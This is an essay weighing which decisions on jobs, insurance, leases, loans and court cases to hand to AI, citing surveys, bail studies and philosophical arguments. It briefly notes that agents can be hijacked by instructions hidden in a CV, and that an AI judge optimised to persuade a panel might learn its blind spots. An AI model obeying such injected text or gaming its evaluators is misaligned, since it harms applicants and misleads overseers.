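# Which decisions on jobs, insurance, leases, loans and court cases should stay with humans rather than AI

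## Five kinds of decision and what it means to hand them to AI

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that a clerk, an underwriter, a recruiter or a judge would otherwise make. A decision counts as automated when it takes effect without a human considering the case. Lenders have worked this way for a long time, and credit scoring, as Sisodia (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, is much older than the current wave of AI. The newer systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can work directly with CVs, medical records and contracts, whereas older software mostly needed numbers in fixed fields. AI now has a part in five kinds of decision that seriously affect people: who gets a job, what an insurer covers, who gets a lease, who gets a loan, and how a court or arbitrator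 resolves a dispute.

### Three roles

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. It can enter into a binding contract on behalf of a person, called its principal, by making or accepting an offer. For example, a tenant might tell an agent to find a two-room flat below a certain rent and sign the lease. If the agent agrees to bad terms, most of the harm falls on the tenant, who chose to use it.

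When an institution such as a bank uses AI to decide about an applicant, the institution picks the software, pays for it and sets its target. The applicant has no part in this and may not know the software exists. In adjudication, by contrast, a judge or arbitrator decides between two parties who want opposite things and owes both of them impartiality. The loser has to comply whether or not the reasoning convinces him.

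One transaction can involve all of these. A lender's model approves a borrower, the lender's system sends the binding offer, the borrower's own agent accepts it, and two years later an arbitrator rules on a disputed late fee. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) takes from administrative law two lasting problems with giving power to an expert body. The body knows more than its overseers do, and its aims may diverge from theirs. Anyone who acts through an agent faces both problems, as does a bank that buys a credit model. So does an applicant who is refused a loan, even though the applicant delegated nothing.

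### Where AI acts today

A loan runs from application through credit score, approval or refusal, price and signature to repayment or, if things go badly, default and collection. AI does most of its work in the early part of that chain, and at some lenders it covers nearly all of it. The clearest case is Upstart (2026), an American company that supplies AI models to more than 100 banks and credit unions. It reported 558,014 loans for the second quarter of 2026. Leaving aside draws on its revolving credit line, 91% of its loans needed no human at the company. For personal loans this means the whole path from rate request to funding, which must include the lender's side of the contract. For car loans and home-equity credit lines the count stops at approval, partly because some jurisdictions require a human to act before the money moves. (The 91% covers only loans that went ahead. About one rate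 inquiry in five became a loan, and the rest include refusals as well as people who decided against borrowing.)

Most lenders have not gone that far. Of the financial firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% had at least a pilot in credit risk modelling. In the Bank of England's older survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions that the regulators have since begun an updated survey.

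Insurance involves two sequences of decisions. In the first, a customer applies for a policy, the insurer assesses the risk (underwriting) and sets a price, and both sides sign. In the second, the customer or a doctor asks for approval of a treatment in advance, which American insurers call prior authorisation, or files a claim afterwards. The insurer approves or denies the request or claim, and the customer may appeal. The best figures are for American health insurers, because sixteen states required the larger ones to answer a questionnaire in the winter of 2024–25. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state regulators, compiled the answers. Of the 93 companies in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 84% used AI. Among companies using or planning to use AI for a given function, the share that already had it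 in production was 62% for claims, 37% for pricing and plan design, and 29% for prior authorisation, according to NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025).

For individual policies, 68% of companies used AI to approve prior authorisations, or planned or were exploring such use, while the share for denials was 12%. One company explained that its model either approves a request or passes it to a human. Insurers reported these figures to their own regulators, so the denial figure may be an underestimate, but it is clear enough that software may approve a request and a clinician has to make any denial. Nine companies used or were considering AI to negotiate bills with doctors outside their networks, which is close to the contracting role, and all nine required human intervention. Insurers are nonetheless starting to use AI agents, and Fenwick's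 *Tracking the evolution of AI insurance regulation* dates their first real use in claims, fraud detection and underwriting to 2025.

Employers advertise a job, sift the applications, test and interview candidates, then make an offer and sign a contract. Later they may promote or dismiss the person they hired. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) lists CV filtering, suitability scoring, online assessments and behavioural analysis among the steps where employers use AI. The first sift is the most automated, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*, which reported on the British data regulator's talks with more than 30 employers.

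It is hard to establish how many employers let software reject applicants. In one 2026 survey of hiring managers, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In another, described in O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 65% said AI rejects applicants before any human looks. Wording may explain part of the gap, because a further 19% in the first survey said AI screens people out by rules humans set, and a manager could easily count that as automatic rejection. Companies that sell CV-writing services ran both surveys, so neither number deserves much weight.

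For a lease, the landlord typically orders a screening report on the applicant, which combines credit history with court and eviction records and often ends in a score or a plain recommendation. The landlord then decides whether to approve the applicant, sets the deposit and rent, and signs the lease. Later the landlord decides whether to renew it and sometimes whether to evict the tenant. AI is used mainly in the screening report and, by some large landlords, to set rents. No regulator questions landlords the way insurance commissioners questioned health insurers, and equally good figures on landlords' use of AI seem to be missing.

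A court case moves from filing through evidence and hearing to findings of fact, judgment, appeal and enforcement. The longest-standing use of prediction software is outside this main sequence, in setting bail, where some judges consult scores that estimate whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. Caputo lists bail, tenancy and credit among the decisions for which researchers have already studied delegation to algorithms. More recently, language models have begun to draft awards for a human to review in arbitration, which is private judging that the parties agree to by contract.

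### From informing to deciding alone

A decision can be handed to AI at four levels. At the first, AI summarises a medical file or lists an applicant's debts without proposing anything. At the second, it recommends, and a human decides every case. At the third, AI's decision takes effect, and a human reviews it afterwards if the person complains or an audit selects the case. At the fourth, AI decides alone. The important boundary is between the second and third levels, because from the third level on, no human considers the case before the decision affects the applicant.

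Engineers have drawn such scales since Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails or needs permission for something risky. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The user is whoever runs the agent, so the scale suits the tenant with a flat-hunting agent well enough but suits a bank badly, because it leaves out the applicant, who has the most at stake.

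People can also delegate a decision fully to a system that has little autonomy in the engineers' sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes, and reserves the top rank for agents that write and run their own code. A credit model that sends each application down one of two fixed paths would be a "router", the second-lowest rank, yet it may refuse thousands of people a day without any human involvement.

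Organisations can easily claim to use AI only at the lower steps of the scale, but keeping to them is hard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, warns of over-reliance even at the first level of autonomy. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, many British employers believed they had a human in the loop, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that this person's involvement was often not meaningful. The regulator treats a decision as automated if the human cannot genuinely influence the outcome. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* therefore classed some employers' hiring systems as solely automated, which means legal safeguards apply.

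American health insurers reported low levels of automation. In 54 of the 84 responses to the NAIC question, insurers said none of their models were fully automated, and in only three did they put the share at 20% or more. But the question excluded generalised linear models, the standard statistical formulas for insurance pricing, and the whole survey excluded fixed scorecards. Insurers are presumably most willing to run these techniques unattended.

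### Rules, scores and language-model agents

A fixed rule is an instruction that someone wrote in advance, such as "refuse any applicant with an eviction case in the past five years". It fails when whoever wrote it made a mistake or did not foresee a situation, such as a tenant who won their eviction case. It then fails the same way every time, but anyone with access to the rule can read it and see what went wrong.

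A statistical score estimates from past cases how likely some outcome is, and the institution sets a cut-off. Even a good score is wrong about a certain share of people, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A score is worse when it is built on prejudiced records or on data from an economy that has since changed. A lender also sees repayment only from people it accepted, so it cannot tell which of the people it refused would have repaid (the problem of selective labels). When one system decides every case, it can make the same mistake in many of them (correlated error). Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes the 2026 global finance survey on how errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated.

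Language-model agents have other problems. Mitchell and colleagues stress that their output varies between similar situations, so two applicants with equivalent CVs may get different answers, and so may one applicant who applies twice. Errors also cascade. If an agent needs ten steps to process a claim and has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole claim right only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). An agent that misreads a payslip early on may then reason correctly from the wrong income. Unlike rules or scores, agents can also be hijacked by text from a malicious outsider, such as an instruction hidden in a CV.

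A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 70% of financial firms named hallucinations (false but plausible output) and other unreliable results as a top risk. It also found that 52% were adopting agents, with more than half of them still at the pilot stage. Real systems often combine techniques. For example, an agent may read the documents, request a score and then check a rule, and an error at any of these steps can cause a wrong refusal.

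### Wrongful denial and wrongful approval

A wrongful denial refuses someone who should have been accepted, and a wrongful approval does the reverse. A stricter cut-off reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful denials. Suppose a lender gains *g* on a loan that is repaid and loses *l* on one that ends in default. If the probability of default is *p*, lending pays when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*, that is, when *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, the cut-off is one in six, or about 17%. The lender therefore refuses an applicant with a 20% risk, although four in five such applicants would have repaid. Those four were wrongly denied if we judge by outcome, but the lender made no mistake given its own interest and what it could know. The formula leaves out what the applicant loses by being refused.

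| Field | Who bears a wrongful denial | Who bears a wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The applicant, who goes without or pays more elsewhere | The lender and its investors; also the borrower, if the debt was too heavy |
| Insurance | The patient or policyholder | The insurer, and other customers through their premiums |
| Jobs | The applicant; the employer too, usually without knowing it | The employer and colleagues; also a new hire who soon loses the job |
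| Leases | The household that has to keep looking | The landlord, through unpaid rent; also a tenant who ends up with an eviction record |
| Court cases | The claimant with a good case who loses | The defendant who must pay on a bad claim |

People who are refused can suffer severe harm. Carroll (2025), presenting *Model act on insurer's use of AI* for the American Medical Association, cited a survey by the health research group KFF in which 26% of patients with denied claims had significant treatment delays and 24% could not get the recommended care. Wrongful approvals, by contrast, show up in the institution's accounts. Upstart expects personal loans from several quarters of 2023 and 2024 to miss their target returns. It can tell because it sees whether those borrowers repay, but no such record exists for the people its models refused.

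In court cases, by contrast, the parties bear the losses from both kinds of error, so the court has no loss of its own to learn from.

### Four views on what to hand over

One view is that AI should make any decision where it gets better results than the people who make it now. An opposing view is that people are owed a human decision on certain matters, so letting a machine decide would wrong them even if it were more accurate. A third view is that the choice should depend on how much harm a wrong decision does and how much of that harm can be undone in practice, with humans keeping the decisions where the harm is large and lasting. A fourth is that AI may sign for the parties or judge between them wherever both sides have agreed to it.

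## The case for delegating wherever AI decides better

Supporters of delegating to AI argue from the purpose of each decision. A lender tries to predict who will repay a loan, and a court exists to apply the law correctly to the facts. If the point is to get the right result, they argue, then whoever or whatever gets it right most often should decide, and people who do worse have no special claim to the job. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), compares judging with medicine, where he thinks we should use a machine that diagnoses illness reliably enough, whether or not we would call it intelligent. The machine only needs to beat the people who do the work now, and supporters think that bar is lower than most of us assume. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, for example, describe American criminal justice as inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken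 in its predictions and unequal in its effects.

### How much people disagree

In the best-known measurement of how much human decisions vary, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the same cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer in 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. He compared underwriters in random pairs, dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, as he explained in remarks reproduced by Conversable Economist (2019). According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% for underwriters, equivalent to quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 for the same policy, and 43% for adjusters valuing identical claims. When Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10%. The three call such variation "noise", the subject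 of their book *Noise* (2021). In an interview for Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, they suggested that an insurer with this much noise may not need underwriters at all.

That conclusion goes further than the audit does. The audit measured disagreement, and underwriters can agree and all be wrong. For any one policy, the average squared error of a group's quotes has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

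Bias is how far the average quote lies from the right premium, and noise is the spread of the quotes around their average. A fixed formula has no noise, because it returns the same answer every time. Suppose the underwriters are right on average but scatter by about $2,000, while a formula always charges $1,500 too much. The formula wins, by 2.25 million to 4 million in squared dollars, and every customer overpays. (Language models, whose answers vary, earn less credit for consistency.)

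Judges differ at least as much as underwriters. TRAC, a research group that compiles American immigration court records, found wide gaps between judges within many of the courts. The widest was in San Francisco, where the most generous judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over the six years to August 2025. In 2007, TRAC had already found denial rates from 9.5% to 91.6% among judges in New York. Raw rates can mislead if some judges hear weaker cases. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites studies that found extreme variation even when cases were assigned at random. Criminal sentencing looks similar. In a study that Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* summarises, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

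Some of this spread comes from differing values. A strict judge and a lenient one may see the same risk but disagree about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or free a dangerous one. Courts can also reduce the spread without software. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, studied Swiss asylum appeals decided by three-judge panels. The judges' preferences varied strongly with their political party, but sitting in panels moderated the effect, even though the chair's view alone settled the outcome in 45% of cases.

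Agreement is also a poor goal by itself. American immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC (2026). Judges who deny almost everyone must agree with each other most of the time, but that agreement is not evidence that they have become more accurate.

### The bail study and what came after it

To show that a machine would decide better, researchers need to use real outcomes to compare its decisions with human ones. The most influential attempt, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Bail suits this comparison because the judges' task was mostly prediction. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, and not the punishment or deterrence they would weigh in sentencing.

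The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and ranked defendants by predicted risk. Judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the ranking, not just the top. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to free high-risk people charged with minor crimes and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

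In simulations, using the model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. Racial disparities also fell. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, though violent crime fell too. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it also outperformed the judges, presumably because it applied their general approach more consistently.

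Later work on the same data has narrowed the claim. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tested whether a judge's choices could make sense given some reasonable preferences and some private information from the courtroom. At least 20% of judges failed this test. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had handled 243,118 cases. The largest mistakes all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and every judge passed the test for defendants in between.

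Delegating decisions to the algorithm only where these judges made systematic mistakes improved the results. When Rambachan and Ludwig replaced all the judges' decisions, the result depended on how much weight one gives to the harm of jailing someone needlessly, and for a middle range of weights the algorithm did no better than the judges or did worse. They measured this by the worst outcome consistent with the data, which is a cautious standard. The finding assumes that judges' preferences depend only on a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's age and whether the charge is a felony. New York rewrote its bail rules in 2019, so these numbers are not a forecast for the city's courts today.

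However, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimated from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that replacing the judge with the county's risk score would have produced more wrong decisions, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. A language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence comparing humans with machines as mixed. The type of tool may partly explain the mixed results. The Wisconsin score adds up points for nine factors and is the same wherever courts use it, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of local cases.

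Averages also hide the judges who do better than the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. The claim that AI decides better is therefore about one system in one place, compared with particular people.

### Volokh's test for judging

In bail cases, researchers can at least check who came back to court, but no later event shows whether a judge read a contract correctly. Volokh proposes a test for rulings of this second kind. An AI and, say, ten average judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would assess them without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. Because the AI has to match the people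 it would replace, one meant for the Supreme Court would be compared with experienced appellate judges rather than average trial judges.

A system built on the same idea would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion was most persuasive. Volokh imagines such systems starting as assistants that draft opinions for a human judge. If judges almost never needed to change the drafts, the system could be allowed to decide cases without a judge checking every opinion, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's every brief once it makes her a partner.

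He would use persuasion as the test only for questions of law. For questions of fact, he would give the contestants recorded testimony from cases where the truth is known from evidence withheld from them, and count how many answers each gets right.

Volokh argues that what counts is whether experts find a machine's opinions consistent with the rules. He is answering the objection that a machine cannot really follow rules because it has no commitment to them. His reply is strengthened by evidence that human judges' stated reasons are not a reliable guide to how they decide either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which judges making bail decisions were given many factors, but a simple rule using two factors best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. They also cite a study of American trademark cases, where courts recite tests with up to thirteen factors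 but appear to use two.

Another objection is that persuasive writing can mislead. Volokh trusts retired judges to see through it after decades of listening to advocates. That seems optimistic for a system optimised to persuade such a panel, since it could learn the judges' blind spots along with the law. Retired judges may also share the prejudices that AI judges are supposed to remove.

The test also needs enough cases to reveal rare errors. A program that goes badly wrong in one case out of a hundred has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of getting through ten test cases without showing the fault. If it replaced every judge, it would repeat that fault in every courtroom, whereas a human judge with the same flaw affects only one. Volokh's figures of ten are only illustrations, and a serious test would need thousands of cases, including unusual ones. Researchers have since begun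 to compare language models with judges on identical cases, but on a much smaller scale.

### When the alternative is no hearing

Some supporters of delegation would accept a machine that is slightly worse than a good judge, because many people never get their case before one. They cannot afford a lawyer, or they give up a valid claim because a ruling would take years. Volokh expects AI judges to open the courts to poor and middle-class litigants because they would be much cheaper and quicker than human judges.

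Suppose 1,000 people have a dispute, and a human court can hear 300 of them and decides 90% correctly, which makes 270 correct rulings. A machine that hears all 1,000 and is right 80% of the time makes 800. It also makes 200 wrong rulings instead of 30, and a wrong ruling can leave someone worse off than no ruling, such as a tenant ordered to pay a debt he never owed. The 300 people who would have had a human judge also face a higher chance of a wrong ruling. A court could avoid that by giving the machine only the cases it would otherwise never reach, but then whether people got a human judge or software would depend on how much money they had.

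Cheap AI might do more good helping litigants than deciding their cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that about 82% of asylum applicants without a lawyer lost in the city's immigration court, compared with 57% of those with one. Lawyers probably choose stronger cases, which would explain some of the gap. But if lawyers' help explains even part of it, AI that helps people prepare their cases would improve their access to justice while leaving the decision to a judge.

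Political choices also contribute to delays. TRAC counted 279 American immigration judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38% of the number employed at the end of 2024. The courts still issued more asylum decisions, and the denial rate rose sharply. Anyone who cites delays as a reason to use AI has to show that faster decisions would still be fair.

The argument for delegating is stronger for approvals, because a patient whose insurer's software approves a treatment in seconds loses nothing by not waiting for a clinician.

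### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of this assumes we can tell who decides better, and selective labels make that hard. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. A human loan officer accepts 600, of whom 60 default. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. Now a company offers a model that would also have accepted 600 applicants, but not quite the same ones.

| Applicants | Number | Defaults |
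|---|---|---|
| Officer and model both accept | 500 | 30 |
| Officer accepts, model refuses | 100 | 30 |
| Officer refuses, model accepts | 100 | unknown |
| Officer and model both refuse | 300 | unknown |

The 100 borrowers the model would have turned down include 30 of the 60 who defaulted. Whether the model beats the officer depends on the 100 people it would have lent to instead. Its loans would have produced 30 defaults if none of those people defaulted, and 130 if all of them did. The model does better than the officer if fewer than 30 of them would have defaulted, but the data can't show how many would have.

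In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a microlender as a graduate student. He could check the cases where the model was stricter than the loan officers, but not those where it would have approved applicants they refused. Those applicants might not have repaid like accepted ones with the same income and credit history, because the officer may have refused them for a reason that never entered the file, such as an employer who would not confirm the job.

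Researchers can recover some of the missing information. Kleinberg and colleagues could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were more lenient than others. In the lending example, suppose a second officer sees a similar group of 1,000 applicants, accepts 700, and has 85 defaults. The extra 100 loans brought 25 extra defaults, so the people just below the first officer's cut-off may have a default risk of about 25%. If the model's 100 additions resemble them, the model does slightly better. This method works only if the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, and it provides no information about people whom both refuse.

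A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the AI's recommendation, while the judge still made every decision. As D'Amour explains, comparing the two groups of decisions also narrows the range of possible results for the AI acting alone, though it never eliminates that range. A lender can narrow it further by granting loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. That costs money, but it is hard to see how else a lender could learn how many good customers it turns away. A court could hardly do the same, because it would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

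Supporters of delegation also reply that selective labels make human mistakes as hard to detect as AI mistakes. I think they are right, though the point has limits.

The loan officer also never learned which of the 400 would have repaid. This missing data is a reason to distrust confident claims about both human and AI decisions, and it doesn't justify treating the human decision as the safe default.

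### Who chooses the goal

Better data would not settle what counts as a good result. A model may estimate that a defendant has a 35% chance of reoffending, but someone has to decide whether that is high enough to jail him, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that no data can answer that question. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how developers label training data, gives the example of courts using estimates of reoffending, which are factual predictions, to make value judgments about bail and sentences.

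Counting the borrower's loss as well as the lender's changes who gets a loan. The lender's cut-off of one in six is based only on its own gain *g* of 10 from a good loan and loss *l* of 50 from a bad one. If a good borrower loses *c* by being refused, lending is worthwhile when the probability of default *p* is below (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + *c* + *l*). If *c* is 20, the cut-off rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. An applicant with a 20% risk of default should then get the loan, although the lender's own cut-off would rule them out. The model's prediction is the same under either cut-off.

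Someone also has to choose which measure of fairness to use. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 future defaulters in the first and 20 in the second. A score flags 80% of the defaulters and 20% of the good borrowers in each group, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 40 would default. In the second it flags 32, of whom 16 would default. A flagged applicant from the second group is therefore much more likely to be a good borrower, yet the lender treats both alike. Unless the groups default at the same rate, no realistic score can equalise both the error rates and the share of flagged applicants who would default.

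Supporters reply that human deciders also make these choices, but without announcing them. A strict judge and a lenient judge apply different cut-offs to the same defendant, and neither has to write theirs down. With a model, a legislature could set one cut-off in public, and voters could object to it. The choice hardly matters if a model can reduce crime without jailing more people, because strict and lenient judges would both have reason to want it.

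This reply works better for courts than for companies. A lender that sets the target for its own model has little reason to count *c*, because the applicant bears that loss. A legislature could require lenders to count it.

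## The case that some decisions are owed to a human being

Some lawyers and philosophers would refuse to let a model decide certain cases even if a legislature required lenders to count the applicant's loss and had proof that the model made fewer mistakes than loan officers or judges. They think a person can be owed a human decision, just as an accused person is owed a trial even when everyone is sure of the verdict. They look for reasons of this kind because complaints about machine errors may not last. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, accept that intelligent machines increasingly outperform human experts, and expect appeals to human intuition and experience to become less convincing.

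### Judges who live under the law they apply

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from democratic equality. In a democracy people govern themselves, so whoever decides a case should also be exposed to decisions of that kind, a requirement they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour today knows she could be the defendant next year. A machine cannot be in the defendant's position, so they argue that it should not judge him, however accurate it is. They write that courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are robot defendants. They admit that people did not invent juries to ensure role-reversibility, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping them.

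A bank officer literally meets the role-reversibility requirement, because she may need a mortgage herself one day. But the argument depends on self-government, and a bank that refuses a loan is declining to risk its own money, not governing the applicant, who can try another bank. The same is true of most employers, insurers and landlords. Someone could stretch the argument to cover a city where nearly all landlords rely on one screening score, but the objection there is to concentrated power, and replacing the score with a single human official would leave that power just as concentrated. Role-reversibility therefore applies to courts and public bodies such as housing authorities. Arbitrators are a doubtful case, since their power comes from the parties' consent.

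Even in court, the exchange of roles is often only theoretical. For example, a citizen who judges asylum claims will never need asylum from her own country. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges must be able to exchange roles with the people they judge, but he sees this requirement as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. This seems right but incomplete. Human judges who were exempt from the law would be a privileged class with little reason to keep it mild, whereas a machine gains nothing from being exempt. But the people who own or train the machine might gain from its exemption, so the same worry applies to them.

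### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, later added that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A judge shows mercy when she could rightly impose the full penalty but chooses a lighter one. A court could program a machine to take two years off the sentence of anyone with a small child at home, but those defendants would just be receiving the sentence the rule prescribes.

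A related idea is conscience, the ability to see that a technically correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. According to Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, conscience rarely matters in most cases but is decisive in some. Occasionally, a case that looks routine also needs it, so a court that wanted to give AI only its routine cases would need someone to read every file to find the exceptions.

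A judge who is free to be merciful is also free to be arbitrary. The gap of three and a half years between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges partly reflects how merciful each judge is, and a defendant who drew the strict one has a fair complaint. Outside criminal law, mercy usually means a loss for someone else. A judge who excuses a tenant's arrears takes money from the landlord, an employer who hires out of pity turns away a better candidate, and an insurer that pays invalid claims uses other customers' premiums. Mercy is therefore a good reason to leave sentencing to humans, but a weak one in most of the other fields. It is stronger when the decider bears the loss, as when an employer forgives a worker's mistake instead of dismissing her, or a lender waives a late fee.

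### Being heard

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication as a process in which the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and arguments for a decision in their favour. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses this definition alongside Jeremy Waldron's view that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If both are right, a decision-maker that cannot understand an argument and be persuaded by it fails to respect the person, even when the decision is correct. If it is also true that machines cannot do this, then only a human may judge.

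The added premise is the weak one. Nobody can argue with a credit score, but a language model can change its answer when a litigant makes a good point, and it is hard to say whether this counts as listening. Human lenders, landlords and recruiters have seldom given refused applicants a hearing, so if the argument applied to them, it would require much more than keeping a human in the job. The argument fits courts best. It also has some force where people have an existing relationship with the organization and their own side to explain, such as an employee facing dismissal or a patient whose insurer wants to deny a claim.

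Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on information that can be quantified, and that this changes the decision itself. A landlord who wants to know whether an applicant will be a good tenant may end up asking only whether the applicant's name appears in eviction records. But a human who relies on the same records has the same problem, and Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often do a poor job of reviewing an algorithm's output.

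### Real reasons, and someone to blame

A person who loses a job or goes to prison can ask whoever made the decision why they made it. Defenders of human decisions hold that the decision-maker owes her the real reasons and must take the blame if they were bad. They argue that blaming software achieves nothing, because it has no conscience or reputation to lose, so a human has to decide.

A bank is answerable for refusing a loan whether a clerk or a model made the decision, so companies can argue that people can still blame the company. But the bank's directors chose a policy for all applicants and never considered this one. They can explain why they use the model, but may be unable to explain why it refused her. An explanation of the policy might satisfy someone applying for a credit card, but it is hard to imagine a court telling a prisoner only that its sentencing software is right more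 often than judges are.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who rejected the argument from role-reversibility, makes a different argument, about reasons. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he imagines two creatures that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The Martian works from the positions of physical particles, and the syntax monster from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both produce the judgment that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian's true answer is about particles and the monster's is about patterns of letters, and neither is even an attempt to justify taking Tom's money. The printed judgment contains legal reasons, but they had no part in producing the result.

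Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a valid legal decision must rest on reasons meant to justify it, even if they fail. AI reaches its results through correlations, which aren't meant to justify anything. On this view, AI cannot make valid legal decisions, even if nobody can tell its judgments from a good judge's. The argument is a response to Volokh, who wants an AI judge to give persuasive reasons for its ruling but deliberately does not ask it to explain how it got there. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that one can often find good reasons afterwards, even for a decision made by looking at the planets. In many disputes several outcomes are defensible and nobody knows in advance which is right, so the winner's claim to be right depends partly on how the court reached its decision.

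Everything here hangs on the premise that AI only correlates. Ebrahimi Afrouzi treats this as built into the technology and compares a machine that acts on reasons to a magical creature, which is too quick. A complete physical description of a judge's brain would also mention only cells and chemicals, and yet we say she ruled for Chris because Tom broke a promise. One sign that she did is that she would have ruled differently if Tom had kept it. Researchers can check this on a machine by changing one fact at a time, and far more easily than on a judge. (The syntax monster would pass that check as well, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi would want something more, and it is not obvious what a test for it would look like.)

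He concedes that a human judge's stated reasons may also hide the real ones, though he thinks we only suspect this of the judge, while we know it of the machine. The suspicion is fairly strong, given the experiment in which most judges' bail decisions fitted a simple two-factor rule.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks his argument extends to loan decisions, but he doesn't work this out, and one of his own examples suggests otherwise. He writes that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because such a forecast rests on correlations anyway. A lender's estimate of default and an insurer's premium look much more like that forecast than like a judgment against Tom. Under his argument, the payment orders that judges in many jurisdictions simply copy from software would also be wrong. He accepts that consequence, but people trying to collect small, undisputed debts might object.

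### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

The security expert Bruce Schneier proposes a simpler division in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He would let machines answer questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, once they do so better than people, and leave humans to decide the right thing to do, especially where values conflict.

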